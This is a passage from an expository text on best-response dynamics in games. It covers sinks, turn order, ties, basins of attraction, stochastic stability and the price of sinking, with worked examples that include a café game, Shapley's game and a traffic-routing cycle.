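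With more players, some games can still produce the two-step cycle. In *Resource Allocation Game on Social Networks* (2018), neighbours on a network propose to each other how often to interact. If they revise one at a time, their proposals always converge. For simultaneous revision, the paper constructs a starting point at which every player proposes a slightly higher frequency to two neighbours and a slightly lower one to two others, and each neighbour who receives a high proposal makes a low one in return. The high and low proposals swap places each round, so they return to their starting values after two rounds.

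Independent inertia removes the alternation. Under this rule, Johnston and colleagues explain, each player can revise with some positive probability at each step, independently of the others, and otherwise keeps the same strategy. In the coordination game, let this probability be 1/2. From (A, B), exactly one player switches with probability 1/2, which produces a match. Both switch with probability 1/4 and neither does with probability 1/4, and in both cases they remain mismatched. The chance of still being mismatched after ten steps is (1/2)¹⁰, less than one in a thousand.

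Inertia works more generally because it allows every single-player best response as well as joint moves, so it cannot have more sinks than one-at-a-time play. In a weakly acyclic game without ties, it leads to a pure equilibrium from every starting point, because the players always have some chance of following a one-at-a-time path to such an equilibrium.

In two-player games with unique best responses, inertia does not change the sinks, because at most one player wants to move at any profile in a sink. With three players, inertia can enlarge them. Suppose a prankster can either ring two flatmates' doorbell or hide. If the bell is ringing, each flatmate wants to go to the door only if the other is not there. If the prankster is hiding, both prefer to sit down. The prankster wants to ring when nobody is at the door and hide when somebody is.

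If the three move one at a time, play never leads to a profile with both flatmates at the door, because neither wants to join the other. The sink is the other six profiles. With inertia, both flatmates may get up together, and the prankster may hide before either sits down again, so all eight profiles belong to the sink.

Some conclusions hold however many players revise at once. In a supermodular game, a higher strategy becomes more attractive to each player as the others choose higher strategies. *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games* (2026) studies the range between the lowest and highest equilibria that play can reach from a given profile. When any group of players respond simultaneously, this range can shrink but never grow, and at most n best responses along any path can change it, where n is the number of players. The coordination game is supermodular if B is ranked above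 A. Its range at (A, B) runs from (A, A) to (B, B), stays the same while both players keep switching at once, and shrinks to a single equilibrium once one of them moves alone.

### Random order or fixed order

A fixed order of turns can keep play in a cycle that a random order would leave. In the referee game from the previous section, Even and Odd play Matching Pennies while the game is open, and the referee wants to close it when both coins show heads. If the order is random, the referee is certain to get a turn eventually while both coins show heads, and play then stops.

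Now suppose the players always move in the order Even, Odd, referee. Starting from two heads with the game open, Even stays put and Odd switches to tails. The coins differ, so the referee leaves the game open. Even then switches to tails and Odd to heads, so the coins differ again on the referee's turn. Next, Even switches to heads and Odd to tails, and the sequence repeats. The referee never gets a turn when both coins show heads, because it always moves right after Odd, whose response always makes the coins differ.

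If Odd moves before Even, the referee always moves right after Even, when the coins match. Both coins show heads on the referee's first or second turn, and the game then closes. The outcome can also depend on who moves first. In the original order, if play starts with both coins showing heads, it cycles for ever if Even moves next but stops immediately if the referee does. The profile alone no longer determines what can happen, so the state must also record whose turn it is.

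A game with n players and M profiles has n × M such states, so the referee game has 24. If best responses are unique, exactly one arrow leaves each state, so each sink is either a single loop of states or a pure equilibrium at which the turn passes from player to player without anyone changing strategy. Rules that give players a longer memory need states that hold even more information.

Heinrich and colleagues give a three-player game with no special roles in which the same thing happens. Each player has two strategies, and there is a single pure equilibrium, which play in random order always reaches. Under the fixed order 1, 2, 3, play from one starting profile enters a cycle of four profiles in which only players 2 and 3 switch strategies. Player 1 would gain by switching at two of the four, and at one of these the switch would lead straight to the equilibrium, but player 1's turn comes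 only at the other two.

Any move made under a fixed order could also occur under a random order, so play still cannot leave a sink of the ordinary best-response graph, but it may visit only part of the sink. An example is Matching Pennies with a third player, an onlooker who wants to match Even. Under random order, play keeps returning to all eight profiles. If the players revise in the order Even, Odd, onlooker, play settles into a loop of six profiles and never returns to those where all three choose heads or all three choose tails.

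For two players with unique best responses, fixed and random turn orders lead to the same cycles and equilibria, because giving another turn to the player who has just moved only delays play. In potential games, play reaches an equilibrium under any order that keeps giving turns to players who can still improve.

### Ties

Under strict improvement, players switch strategies only if their payoff rises, while under weak improvement they may also switch if it stays the same.

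A small change to the 3×3 game shows how a tie can let play leave a cycle. Let x be Column's payoff from R when Row plays T or M. This payoff was 1 in the original table. The cycle in the upper-left block is a sink for the following values of x.

| Value of x | Best responses | Strict better responses | Weak better responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Sink | Sink | Sink |
| Exactly 0 | Sink | Sink | Not a sink |
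| Above 0 and below 3 | Sink | Not a sink | Not a sink |
| 3 or more | Not a sink | Not a sink | Not a sink |

When x is 0, Column gets 0 at (T, L) and would still get 0 by switching to R. Weak improvement allows that switch, after which Row gains by switching to B. This brings play to (B, R), where either player would lower their own payoff by switching, so play never returns to the cycle.

An arbitrarily small change to x removes this tie. Better responses can then leave the cycle if x is slightly above 0, but not if it is slightly below. How a tie is broken can therefore determine a game's sinks.

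Ties can also merge sinks. Suppose a bystander to Matching Pennies chooses whether to wear a hat, which affects nobody's payoff. Under strict improvement the bystander never moves, so the game has two sinks of four profiles each, one with the hat on and one with it off. Under weak improvement the bystander may put on the hat or take it off at any time, so all eight profiles form one sink.

Under weak improvement, a pure equilibrium that is not strict does not form a sink by itself. It belongs to a larger sink if play can return to it from every profile reachable from it, as with (A, A) when the bystander watches the coordination game. Otherwise it is transient, as (Top, Left) was in the earlier example.

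The fact about wide and narrow rules applies only if one rule includes the other, which depends on how both treat ties. If best responses allow ties and better responses do not, neither rule includes the other. In the earlier example, (Top, Left) is a sink under strict better responses. Under best responses with ties, Row may leave it by switching to Bottom, which is also a best response, so (Top, Left) contains no sink of the best-response graph with ties.

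Authors use the term "sink equilibrium" under all of these conventions. Mirrokni and Skopalik count a best response as a move only if it improves the mover's payoff, so every pure equilibrium is a sink. Abbadi and colleagues define sinks by weak better responses, as does *Swim till You Sink*. Konda and colleagues use the term for both best and better responses, with ties included. They apply it to the long-run distribution of play over the closed set rather than to the set itself. In strict games the differences over ties disappear, but the term can still refer to either the best-response or the better-response graph.

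Neither treatment of ties is clearly right, because an indifferent player has no reason either to switch or to stay. *Swim till You Sink* includes moves between tied strategies but gives them a probability that shrinks towards zero. A set that play can leave only through ties is then a "pseudosink", where play stays for a long time before escaping.

The cycle in the 3×3 game with x = 0 is a pseudosink. If Column takes the tied move one time in a thousand when it is available, play starting at (T, L) takes about 8,000 steps on average to reach the equilibrium. Strict improvement describes the first few hundred steps well, and weak improvement correctly identifies where play ends.

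## Why the outcome depends on where play starts

When a game has several sinks, the sink that play reaches depends on the starting profile and often on which players move first.

*Dynamics in stochastic evolutionary models* (Levine and Modica, 2016) defines the basin of a recurrent class as the set of states from which the process reaches that class with probability 1. A state from which the process can reach more than one recurrent class belongs to no basin.

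In one example, five players each choose G or B, and each earns the average payoff from being paired with the other four. Each player in a pair earns 2 if both play G, 1 if both play B, and 0 otherwise, so G gives a player the higher payoff when more than a third of that player's opponents play it. All-G and all-B are both pure equilibria. If only one player plays G, only that player wants to switch, and play ends at all-B. If three or more play G, everybody prefers G, and play ends at all-G.

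When exactly two players play G, the next move determines where play ends. Each of those two has only one opponent out of four playing G and wants to switch to B. Each of the other three has two opponents playing G and wants to switch to G. The next player to move is one of these three with probability 3/5, so play ends at all-G with probability 3/5 and at all-B with probability 2/5. Of the game's 32 profiles, 16 lie in the basin of all-G and six in the basin of all-B. The other ten, in which exactly two players play G, lie in neither.

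The absorption probability is the probability that play starting from a given profile ends in a given sink. It is 1 throughout the sink's basin and 0 at any profile with no path to the sink.

### A game with two cycles

The outcome can also depend on the starting point in games where play never comes to rest. Suppose Row and Column each choose one of two cafés and one of two tables there. Row's strategies are U1 and U2 for the tables in the first café, and D1 and D2 for those in the second. Column's strategies for the same four tables are L1, L2, R1 and R2, respectively. Both players get nothing if they are in different cafés. In the same café, Row prefers to share a table and Column prefers to sit apart.

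| | L1 | L2 | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U1 | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| U2 | 2, 3 | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| D1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 2 | 2, 3 |
| D2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 3 | 3, 2 |

The game has no pure equilibrium. When the players are in the same café, one of them always wants to change tables, and play in the first café goes round as in Matching Pennies:

(U1, L1) → (U1, L2) → (U2, L2) → (U2, L1) → (U1, L1)

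Neither player wants to switch to the other café, where they would sit alone and get nothing. The blocks U×L and D×R are therefore sinks. The game is not strict, because Row is indifferent between D1 and D2 when Column plays L1, but every best response is unique.

At the eight remaining profiles, the players are in different cafés and both want to move. From (U1, R1), Row's best response is D1, which leads to D×R, and Column's is L2, which leads to U×L. Whoever moves first joins the other player, and both stay in that café from then on. If Row gets each turn with probability p and Column with probability 1 − p, play ends in D×R with probability p and in U×L with probability 1 − p.

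| Starting block | If Row moves first | If Column moves first | Probability of ending in U×L |
|---|---|---|---|
| U×L | U×L | U×L | 1 |
| U×R | D×R | U×L | 1 − p |
| D×L | U×L | D×R | p |
| D×R | D×R | D×R | 0 |

Doubling every payoff in D×R would not change anything in this table. Both players would then do better in the second café, but a player's best response depends only on where the other player is now, so players who start in the worse café would stay there.

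### With two players, only the first mover matters

The café game is typical of two-player games with unique best responses. Suppose play starts at (r, c) and Row moves first. Row replaces r with the best response to c, and the players then in effect alternate, so the path from then on depends only on c. If Column moves first, the path depends only on r.

In the graph that Karelas and colleagues use, the arrows from any strategy lead to exactly one cycle, its destination. If r and c have the same destination, the profile (r, c) lies in that sink's basin. Otherwise, play goes to c's destination with probability p and to r's with probability 1 − p. Every absorption probability in such a game is therefore 0, p, 1 − p or 1.

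This determines the sizes of the basins. If a share α of Row's strategies and a share β of Column's strategies lead to a sink, then a share αβ of all profiles lead to it whoever moves first, and these form its basin. A share (1 − α)(1 − β) never lead to it, and for the rest, whether play reaches it depends on who moves first. In the café game α and β are both 1/2, so each sink's basin contains a quarter of the profiles, and in the other half the first mover determines which sink play reaches.

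Games often have more than one sink. Karelas and colleagues show that if two players have n strategies each and all payoffs are random and independent, the average number of sinks grows like half the natural logarithm of n. For 100 strategies each, their formula gives between two and three sinks. If both players always receive the same random payoff, every sink is a pure equilibrium and there are about n/2.

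With so many equilibria, one might hope that play would favour the good ones. Collevecchio, Mimun and colleagues (2024), in *Basins of Attraction in Two-Player Random Ordinal Potential Games*, measured how far it does in random potential games with K strategies per player. Row always moves first in their model, so the starting row is irrelevant and each basin consists of whole columns. They rank the equilibria from the best value of the potential to the worst. As K grows, the expected basin of the equilibrium with rank εK approaches

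e^√(1 − 2ε) columns,

where ε runs from 0 to 1/2 because there are about K/2 equilibria. The best equilibrium attracts about 2.7 columns on average, and the worst attracts hardly any column except its own.

This is a mild advantage. From a random starting profile, play ends in the better half of the equilibria about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if one were picked at random. The starting column affects where play ends far more than the quality of the equilibria does.

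### Absorption probabilities with more players

With three or more players, chance can affect the outcome at many points during play. Suppose the referee who watches Even and Odd play Matching Pennies now has three options: keep the game open, close it on heads, or close it on tails. If the referee closes it on heads, Even and Odd each do better showing heads, whatever the other does, and likewise for tails. The referee prefers to close on whichever face both coins show, and to keep the game open when the coins differ. The game has two sinks, both pure equilibria: S1, closed on heads with both coins showing heads, and S2, closed on tails with both coins showing tails.

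Let a be the open profile with two heads. At a, Odd wants to switch to tails and the referee wants to close the game. If all players are equally likely to get each turn, each of these two moves comes first with probability 1/2. The referee's move leads to S1. After Odd's move, only Even wants to switch, and doing so leads to b, the open profile with two tails. From b, the referee's move leads to S2, and Odd's move, followed by Even's, leads back to a.

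Write h(a) and h(b) for the probabilities of ending in S1 from a and from b. Then

h(a) = ½h(b) + ½ and h(b) = ½h(a),

so h(a) = 2/3 and h(b) = 1/3. The same answer comes from adding up the routes. From a, play reaches S1 at once with probability 1/2, after one full round of the coins with probability 1/8, after two rounds with probability 1/32, and so on, and these probabilities sum to 2/3.

Every finite game works this way. Let Q be the matrix of one-step probabilities between transient profiles, and let r be the column of one-step probabilities from each transient profile into the sink in question. From each profile, play either enters the sink at once or moves to another transient profile and continues from there, so the absorption probabilities h satisfy

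h = Qh + r, and therefore h = (I − Q)⁻¹r,

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists because play eventually leaves the transient profiles, which means that the powers of Q shrink to zero and the sum I + Q + Q² + … converges. This sum is the inverse. Its entry in row i and column j is the average number of visits to profile j when play starts at i.

In the example, with a listed first and the moves by Even left out,

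| | To a | To b | Straight to S1 (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| From b | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The first two columns are Q, and (I − Q)⁻¹ has 4/3 on its diagonal and 2/3 elsewhere. Play that starts at a visits that state 4/3 times on average, and each visit has a 1/2 chance of leading straight to S1, so the probability of reaching S1 is again 2/3. Turns in which nobody switches slow play but don't change h.

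How much the starting point matters depends on q, the probability that the referee moves before Odd. The chance of ending in S1 is 1/(2 − q) from a and (1 − q)/(2 − q) from b. With q = 9/10, these chances are about 91% and 9%, so the starting point nearly determines the outcome. They are about 53% and 47% with q = 1/10, because play usually cycles through the coin positions several times before the referee gets a turn at the right moment.

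In large games with many players, the order of moves can matter even more. Johnston and colleagues prove that when the number of strategies per player is small compared with the number of players, almost every random game lets play reach every pure equilibrium from any profile that is not one. If such a game has two or more pure equilibria, the basin of each contains only the equilibrium itself. When play starts at any other profile, the choice of profile affects only the probability of reaching each equilibrium.

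Play can also end in a sink that contains no pure equilibrium. Collevecchio, Nguyen and Zhong (2024) call such sinks traps in *Finding pure Nash equilibria in large random games*, which studies games with two actions per player and possible ties in payoffs. They prove that, with high probability, play in these games reaches a pure equilibrium before it reaches any trap.

### From a starting distribution to a distribution over sinks

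The starting profile is often uncertain. If play starts at profile i with probability μ(i), it ends in a given sink with probability Σ μ(i)h(i), where h(i) is the probability of reaching that sink from i. The game therefore maps each starting distribution to a distribution over its sinks. *Swim till You Sink* proposes this mapping as "the meaning of the game", instead of selecting an equilibrium, and gives an algorithm to compute it.

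Unlike the basic process, the algorithm lets players switch to any better response, with probability proportional to the mover's gain. From (U1, R1) in the café game, Row and Column can each gain 3 or 2 by changing cafés, so each café still has probability 1/2. But if all of Row's payoffs were ten times as large, Row's possible gains would total 50 against Column's 5, and play would end in D×R with probability 10/11. Game theorists usually treat such a change of units as irrelevant, and it has no effect on best responses. The computed probabilities therefore depend on a comparison between the players' payoff scales that may have no real basis.

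Ties make the calculation difficult, because tied moves have a probability proportional to a number ε that shrinks to zero. With a tiny ε in the matrix, rounding errors can swamp the solution of h = Qh + r, and solving the equations with ε left as a symbol takes too long in large games. The algorithm instead simplifies the graph until the ties no longer matter:

1. Shrink each sink to a single node.
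2. Find the strongly connected components of the graph without its tied moves. A component that play can leave only through a tie is a pseudosink.
3. Shrink each pseudosink to a single node and replace its tied exits with ordinary moves.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no pseudosink remains, since the new moves can create new components.
5. Delete the remaining tied moves outside the sinks and solve h = Qh + r.

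Step 3 needs a probability for each exit. When ε is tiny, play stays inside the pseudosink for so long that the profile where it entered stops mattering. To show this, the proof splits the visit after about 1/√ε steps. By then play has settled into its long-run frequencies, and the chance that it has already left is at most a constant times √ε, which goes to zero as ε does. The probability of an exit is therefore proportional to the share of time play spends at the profile where the exit starts, multiplied by the coefficient of ε for that move. Suppose the only exits are two equally likely tied moves to different sinks, one from a profile where play spends 40% of its time and the other from a profile where it spends 10%. Play then ends in the first sink with probability 80% and in the second with probability 20%, whichever profile in the pseudosink it starts from.

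The procedure must finish because each round reduces the largest number of tied moves that any profile needs to reach a sink. Once that number is zero, every profile can reach a sink through ordinary moves alone. As ε approaches zero, play almost surely reaches a sink this way before it makes a tied move, so step 5 can delete the rest.

*Swim till You Sink* gives two bounds on the running time. The theorem's bound is |E|^(4/3), where |E| is the number of arrows in the graph, and the more detailed analysis gives |E|^(1+δ) for any δ above zero, which is close to linear when δ is small. A game with ten players, two strategies each and no ties has 1,024 profiles and 5,120 arrows, so |E|^(4/3) is about 88,000. Standard elimination on a system with one equation per profile takes on the order of 1,024³ operations, or about a billion. Constant factors could change the comparison considerably, and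 the number of arrows grows exponentially with the number of players.

The exact algorithm covers starting distributions over pure profiles. For starts in mixed strategies, the paper uses simulation. Each simulation starts from a random mixed profile, often drawn uniformly, and runs the noisy replicator dynamics, a learning process in which players shift weight towards better strategies with some random error. Many such runs give an estimate of where play ends.

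The experiments used random games with two to twelve players and two to twelve strategies per player. Almost certainly no game had both twelve players and twelve strategies per player, since such a game has nearly nine trillion strategy profiles. One example used 40 independent runs for each sampled start, and all the calculations ran on an Apple M2 processor.

The simulations counted as accurate enough when the total variation distance between the running average and the final average of the same experiment fell below 1%. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. A small value shows that the estimate had stopped changing, which is weaker evidence of accuracy than a comparison with exact probabilities.

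### Rare mistakes connect the sinks

Everything so far assumes that players never choose a worse strategy. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) studies what happens if they occasionally do. Mistakes can take play out of any sink, unlike the tied moves in *Swim till You Sink*, which lead out of pseudosinks but never out of sinks. If every strategy could be chosen by mistake, play can get from any profile to any other, so all the profiles form one recurrent class.

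Without mistakes, each sink has its own stationary distribution, which gives the long-run share of time spent at each profile. Every weighted average of these distributions is also stationary, and for a given starting profile the weights are the probabilities of being absorbed into each sink. When players sometimes make mistakes, there is only one stationary distribution, and play approaches the same long-run shares from any start. As mistakes become rarer, these shares concentrate on some of the original sinks. The profiles that keep a positive share in the limit are called stochastically stable.

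Young's players also have a short memory. Each player looks at a random sample of k of the m most recent plays and chooses a best response to it, as Bokrantz (2010) describes in *Nash equilibrium selection by convention*. Bokrantz illustrates the model with a stag hunt. Two players who both hunt stag get 4 each, and two who both hunt hare get 2 each. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets nothing. Without mistakes, either equilibrium can become the convention, and more stag hunting in the early history makes the stag convention more likely. With rare mistakes, the players are at the hare equilibrium nearly all the time, even though both would prefer the stag equilibrium.

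This happens because it takes fewer mistakes to upset the stag convention than the hare convention. A player who samples ten plays does better to hunt hare after seeing four hares, but must see seven stags before hunting stag is better. As mistakes become rarer, a run of seven becomes far less likely than a run of four.

Young's theorem makes this kind of counting exact. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (2026) applies the theorem to a learning process and states its conditions. As ε approaches zero, the process with mistakes must converge to the process without them, and the probability of each possible transition must shrink in proportion to ε^ρ, where ρ is the transition's resistance. If mistakes are independent and each has a probability of order ε, the resistance is the number of mistakes the transition needs. The resistance from one recurrent class to another is the smallest total resistance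 along any path from the first to the second.

The classes can be compared using rooted trees. In a tree rooted at one class, every other class has one outgoing arrow, and following the arrows from any class leads to the root. The root's stochastic potential is the smallest total resistance along the arrows of any tree with that root. A state is stochastically stable exactly when it belongs to a class with the lowest stochastic potential.

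Trees appear because the long-run share of a state in a Markov chain is proportional to a sum over all the trees that lead to it, where each tree contributes the product of its transition probabilities. Multiplying powers of ε adds their exponents, so when ε is tiny the tree with the smallest total resistance outweighs the rest. *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* interprets the stochastic potential of a class as the leading exponent of the probability of moving into it from all the other classes.

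Suppose there are three classes, A, B and C. Going from A to B takes one mistake, from B to C one, from A to C two, from B to A two, and from C to either of the others three. The tree with root C that requires the fewest mistakes runs from A to B to C and requires two. The minimum for root A or root B is four, because those trees must include an arrow out of C, so only C is stochastically stable. According to *Stable states of perturbed Markov chains* (2015), finding the tree with the fewest mistakes for one root takes time of order n² in a graph with n nodes, so checking every root takes time of order n³.

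In the café game, a single mistake can move play from either sink to the other. If Row goes to the second café by mistake while play is in U×L, and Column gets the next turn, Column follows. Each sink's only tree is a single arrow of resistance 1, so both sinks are stochastically stable. Exchanging the two cafés leaves the game unchanged, so in the long run play spends exactly half of the time in each sink, wherever it started.

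Details of the learning rule can also undo the selection. Bokrantz describes a variant by Sjaak Hurkens in which players may draw the same past play several times into one sample. A single mistake can then fill the whole sample and may be enough to overturn either convention in the stag hunt, so both survive. Selection also does not follow one simple criterion in general. According to *The Evolution of Conventions*, the stable equilibria in games with two players and two strategies are essentially the risk-dominant ones, which players prefer when they are quite unsure what the other will do, but in larger games stability and risk dominance differ.

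### How long the start matters

Both descriptions of play can be correct for the same game at different times. Suppose Row and Column are equally likely to get each turn in the café game, and one time in a thousand the mover picks at random from all four strategies. Half of these random choices take the mover to the other café, and half the time after that, the other player moves next and follows. Play therefore changes cafés about once every 4,000 steps. If play starts in U×L, the chance that it is in that sink falls over time as follows.

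| Steps since the start | Approximate chance of being in U×L |
|---|---|
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 80% |
| 10,000 | 50% |

The unperturbed process is almost accurate for the first hundred steps, and after ten thousand steps it no longer matters where play started. In between, neither description is accurate on its own.

The gap between the two time scales widens quickly when leaving a sink takes several mistakes. Levine and Modica define the radius of a recurrent class as the smallest number of mistakes that can move play from that class to another. The average time to leave grows like 1/ε raised to the power of the radius. In their five-player game, the radius is 2 for all-B and 3 for all-G. If players choose at random one time in a hundred, their transition probabilities imply that all-B lasts about 17,000 steps on average and all-G about 3.3 million. In the long run, play is at all-G about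 200 times as often as at all-B, but a group that starts at all-B and makes only a thousand moves will probably end there.

Most of the waiting consists of failed attempts. Someone plays B by mistake at all-G, perhaps a second player does too, and then they switch back. Levine and Modica show that the successful passage is short, and its average length stays bounded however rare mistakes become. An observer would therefore see long periods at one equilibrium, separated by abrupt changes to another. During each long period, the unperturbed process describes play well.

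A large population can take an extremely long time to switch conventions. Sandholm's *History Independent Prediction in Evolutionary Game Theory* (1998) considers 200 people in a coordination game in which Up pays 2 and Down pays 1. Everyone starts by playing Down, and in each period each person independently tries the other strategy with probability 0.1. Up becomes the best response only if more than a third of them try it in the same period. This first happens after about 6.57 × 10¹⁸ periods on average, or 200 billion years if a period lasts one second. Sandholm concludes that in such settings it is better to predict the convention that the initial behaviour leads to, unless the population is small and stays small. If the population keeps growing, even slowly, and experiments are rare enough, it will almost certainly never switch.

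Changing who interacts with whom can reverse this conclusion. In another model that Sandholm discusses, people stand in a circle and play only with their two neighbours. A person with one neighbour playing Up and one playing Down does better with Up. If two adjacent people play Up by mistake in the same period, their outer neighbours switch to Up in the next period, and Up keeps spreading round the circle by two people per period. With twelve people, everybody plays Up five periods after the two mistakes. Two mistakes are enough even in a population of a million, whereas reversing the change would take simultaneous mistakes by at least half of the population. In this model, the long-run prediction becomes relevant soon, and the initial convention is a poor guide to later behaviour.

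Play usually reaches a sink much faster in two-player games. Heinrich and colleagues show that when two players with m strategies each take turns in a large random game, the probability that play has not entered a cycle or equilibrium after x√(2m) steps is about e^(−x²/2). With 100 strategies each, play has a roughly 99% chance of reaching its sink within about 42 steps. A random order of turns takes about twice as long. So if mistakes are much rarer than one in a hundred moves, play in such a game usually settles into the sink determined by its start before the first mistake.

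## How often each profile is played and how well players do

Play inside a sink keeps returning to every profile in it, but it can spend far more time at some profiles than at others. These shares of time determine each player's average payoff, and therefore whether players do better or worse in the sink than at a Nash equilibrium.

### Long-run shares of time

The stationary distribution of a sink gives each profile s in it a probability π(s). These probabilities add up to 1 and satisfy

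π(s) = Σₜ π(t)P(t, s) for every profile s in the sink,

where P(t, s) is the probability of moving from t to s in one step. If chance picks the current profile according to π, the next profile therefore has the same distribution. Every sink has exactly one such distribution. With probability 1, the share of steps that play spends at s approaches π(s), wherever in the sink it started.

The equation also means that play enters each profile as often as it leaves. The sink of Shapley's game is a cycle of six profiles, and in each profile one player beats the other. The loser gets the turn with probability 1/2 and then moves play to the next profile. Play therefore leaves profile s on a fraction π(s)/2 of all steps. This fraction must be the same for all six profiles, so each has π(s) = 1/6.

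In this game, a win is worth 1, a loss 0 and a tie −1. Each player wins at three of the sink's six profiles and loses at the other three, for an average payoff of 1/2. In the mixed equilibrium, each player wins, loses and ties a third of the time, for an expected payoff of (1 + 0 − 1)/3 = 0. If a tie were worth −10, the equilibrium payoff would drop to −3, but the average in the sink would still be 1/2, because play there never reaches a tie.

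Laboratory evidence suggests that averages over a cycle can describe real behaviour. *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* (2013) reports experiments in which groups of eight people played such cyclic games in continuous time. When players could adjust only slowly, the group's mix of strategies moved in distinct cycles. Nash equilibrium approximated average play fairly well, but the time average of a best-response cycle explained some regularities that the equilibrium did not.

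The share of time play spends at a profile differs from the probability of finding play there on a particular date. Suppose that only actual switches count as steps in Shapley's game. Play that starts at (Rock, Scissors) then returns there every six steps, so the probability of finding it there is 1 at those steps and 0 at all others. This probability never converges, although the share of time is still 1/6. Such a chain is called periodic. In the basic process, a player who has just switched may also get the next turn and stay put. Because these idle turns come at random, the process is not periodic, and the probability of finding play at any one of the six profiles on a distant date approaches 1/6.

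With three players, the profiles' shares can be unequal even if everyone gets the same number of turns. In the version of Matching Pennies with an onlooker who wants to match Even, all eight profiles belong to the sink. Solving the equation for π gives the following shares.

| Even's and Odd's coins | Onlooker matches Even | Onlooker does not match Even |
|---|---|---|
| Same face | 15% | 10% |
| Different faces | 20% | 5% |

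Each cell describes two profiles, so the onlooker wins 70% of the time, compared with 50% in a mixed equilibrium. The onlooker is wrong most often when the other two coins match, because Even has just switched.

The shares also change when one player moves more often than the other. If Row gets each turn in Shapley's game with probability p, play stays for an average of 1/p steps at a profile where Row is losing and 1/(1 − p) steps at one where Column is losing. Each profile where Row loses then has a share of (1 − p)/3, and each profile where Row wins has a share of p/3. Row's average payoff is p and Column's is 1 − p, so Row averages 0.9 if it gets nine turns in ten. The sink still consists of the same six profiles, and the two players' payoffs still add up to 1 per step.

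Biggar and Shames write that all best-response chains for a two-player game have the same stationary distributions, because only one chain can run round a given cycle. This is correct if only changes of strategy count as steps, but not if the chain also counts turns on which a player keeps the same strategy.

### The price of sinking

To compare outcomes for the whole group, we need a social value W(s) for each profile, such as the sum of the players' payoffs. The value of a sink Q is its long-run average, W(Q) = Σ π(s)W(s). Goemans and colleagues define the price of sinking as

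OPT / min W(Q),

where OPT is the highest social value of any profile and the minimum is over all sinks. If W measures a cost, the price is the highest average cost of any sink divided by the lowest cost of any profile. In both cases, a price of 1 means that even the worst sink is as good as the best profile, and a higher price is worse.

The price of anarchy, an older measure, is the same ratio with the worst Nash equilibrium, pure or mixed, in place of the worst sink. If every sink is a pure equilibrium, the price of sinking cannot exceed the price of anarchy. In other games, either can be larger. For example, if a tie in Shapley's game pays each player −1/2, the players earn a total of 1 at every profile in the sink. This is the highest total in the game, so the price of sinking is 1. Their expected total in the mixed equilibrium is 1/3, so the price of anarchy is 3.

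### A bad sink in a game with good equilibria

Goemans and colleagues constructed a game in which the price of sinking is far larger than the price of anarchy. Each of n agents can act responsibly, act irresponsibly or do nothing. Acting responsibly always gives a payoff of 1. Each agent who acts irresponsibly picks a number from 1 to n, and one of these agents gets a payoff of 2 while the others get nothing. If k agents act irresponsibly, the remainder when the sum of their numbers is divided by k determines which of them gets the 2. The social value is the number of responsible agents, plus 2 if anyone is irresponsible.

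An agent who can see the others' choices can always win the prize. Since k is at most n, the agent can produce any remainder by choosing a number from 1 to n, including the remainder that selects that agent. Every best response is therefore irresponsible.

Suppose ten agents all start responsible, for a social value of 10. The first to turn irresponsible takes the prize, which raises the social value to 11, the highest possible. The next gives up a payoff of 1 and takes the prize from the first, who is left with nothing. This lowers the social value to 10, and each further agent who does the same lowers it by 1. Once all ten are irresponsible, the social value is 2. The agents then keep changing their numbers to take the prize from each other, and nobody goes back to acting responsibly.

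The profiles in which everyone is irresponsible form the only sink, so the price of sinking is (n + 1)/2, or 5.5 for ten agents. Goemans and colleagues can bring this price close to n by reducing the prize from 2 to 1 + ε, which makes the best social value n + ε and the sink's value 1 + ε.

The Nash equilibria of the original game are nearly optimal. Any agent can guarantee a payoff of 1 by acting responsibly, so in any equilibrium each agent's expected payoff is at least 1 and the expected social value is at least n. The price of anarchy is therefore at most 1 + 1/n. Irresponsible strategies give a high payoff only to an agent who knows the others' numbers. If nine irresponsible agents picked their numbers at random, the tenth would win the prize with probability 1/10 whichever number it chose, for an expected payoff of 0.2. In best-response play, the agent who moves can see the current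 numbers, but it keeps this advantage only until another agent moves.

This game is a valid-utility game, a class that also includes models of auctions and of where firms locate. In these games, an additional action never lowers the social value, and it adds less when other agents are already doing more. Each agent earns at least as much as their participation adds to the social value, and the agents' total payoff does not exceed the social value. Adrian Vetta had proved that the price of anarchy in such games is at most 2. Goemans and colleagues prove that the price of sinking is at most n + 1, so their example is almost as bad as possible.

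The proof looks at one random move from a profile T. Whoever moves earns at least as much as they would by switching to their part in the best profile, and therefore at least as much as that action would add to the social value. Added up over all n agents, these contributions come to at least OPT − W(T), because each action adds most when the others have not yet been added. The social value after a move is at least the mover's payoff, so its expected value is at least (OPT − W(T))/n. In the long run, one more move does not change the average social value V. This gives

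V ≥ (OPT − V)/n, and therefore V ≥ OPT/(n + 1).

Results are much better in basic-utility games, where each agent earns exactly what their participation adds to the social value. These are potential games, so play settles at pure equilibria and the price of sinking is at most 2. Goemans and colleagues show that the expected social value comes within ε·OPT of half the optimum after a number of random best responses proportional to n log(1/ε).

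### Routing traffic

The price of sinking can also have an upper bound that does not depend on the number of players. Goemans and colleagues prove this for routing games in which each agent sends a fixed amount of traffic along a single route. Mirrokni's doctoral thesis, *Approximation Algorithms for Distributed and Selfish Agents* (2005), contains a worked example with no pure equilibrium.

Two agents send traffic between the same two points. Agent 1 sends one unit and agent 2 sends two. The delay on each of six roads depends on its total traffic x:

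| Road | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | x + 33 | 13x | 3x² | 6x² | x² + 44 | 47x |

Route P1 uses road 6, P2 uses roads 3 and 5, P3 uses roads 3, 4 and 2, and P4 uses roads 1 and 2. An agent's cost is the total delay on their route multiplied by the amount they send. Best responses lead from every starting profile to the following cycle, with agent 1's route written first in each profile.

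| Profile | Cost to agent 1 | Cost to agent 2 | Total cost | Next switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (P1, P2) | 47 | 120 | 167 | Agent 1 to P3, for a cost of 46 |
| (P3, P2) | 46 | 150 | 196 | Agent 2 to P4, for a cost of 148 |
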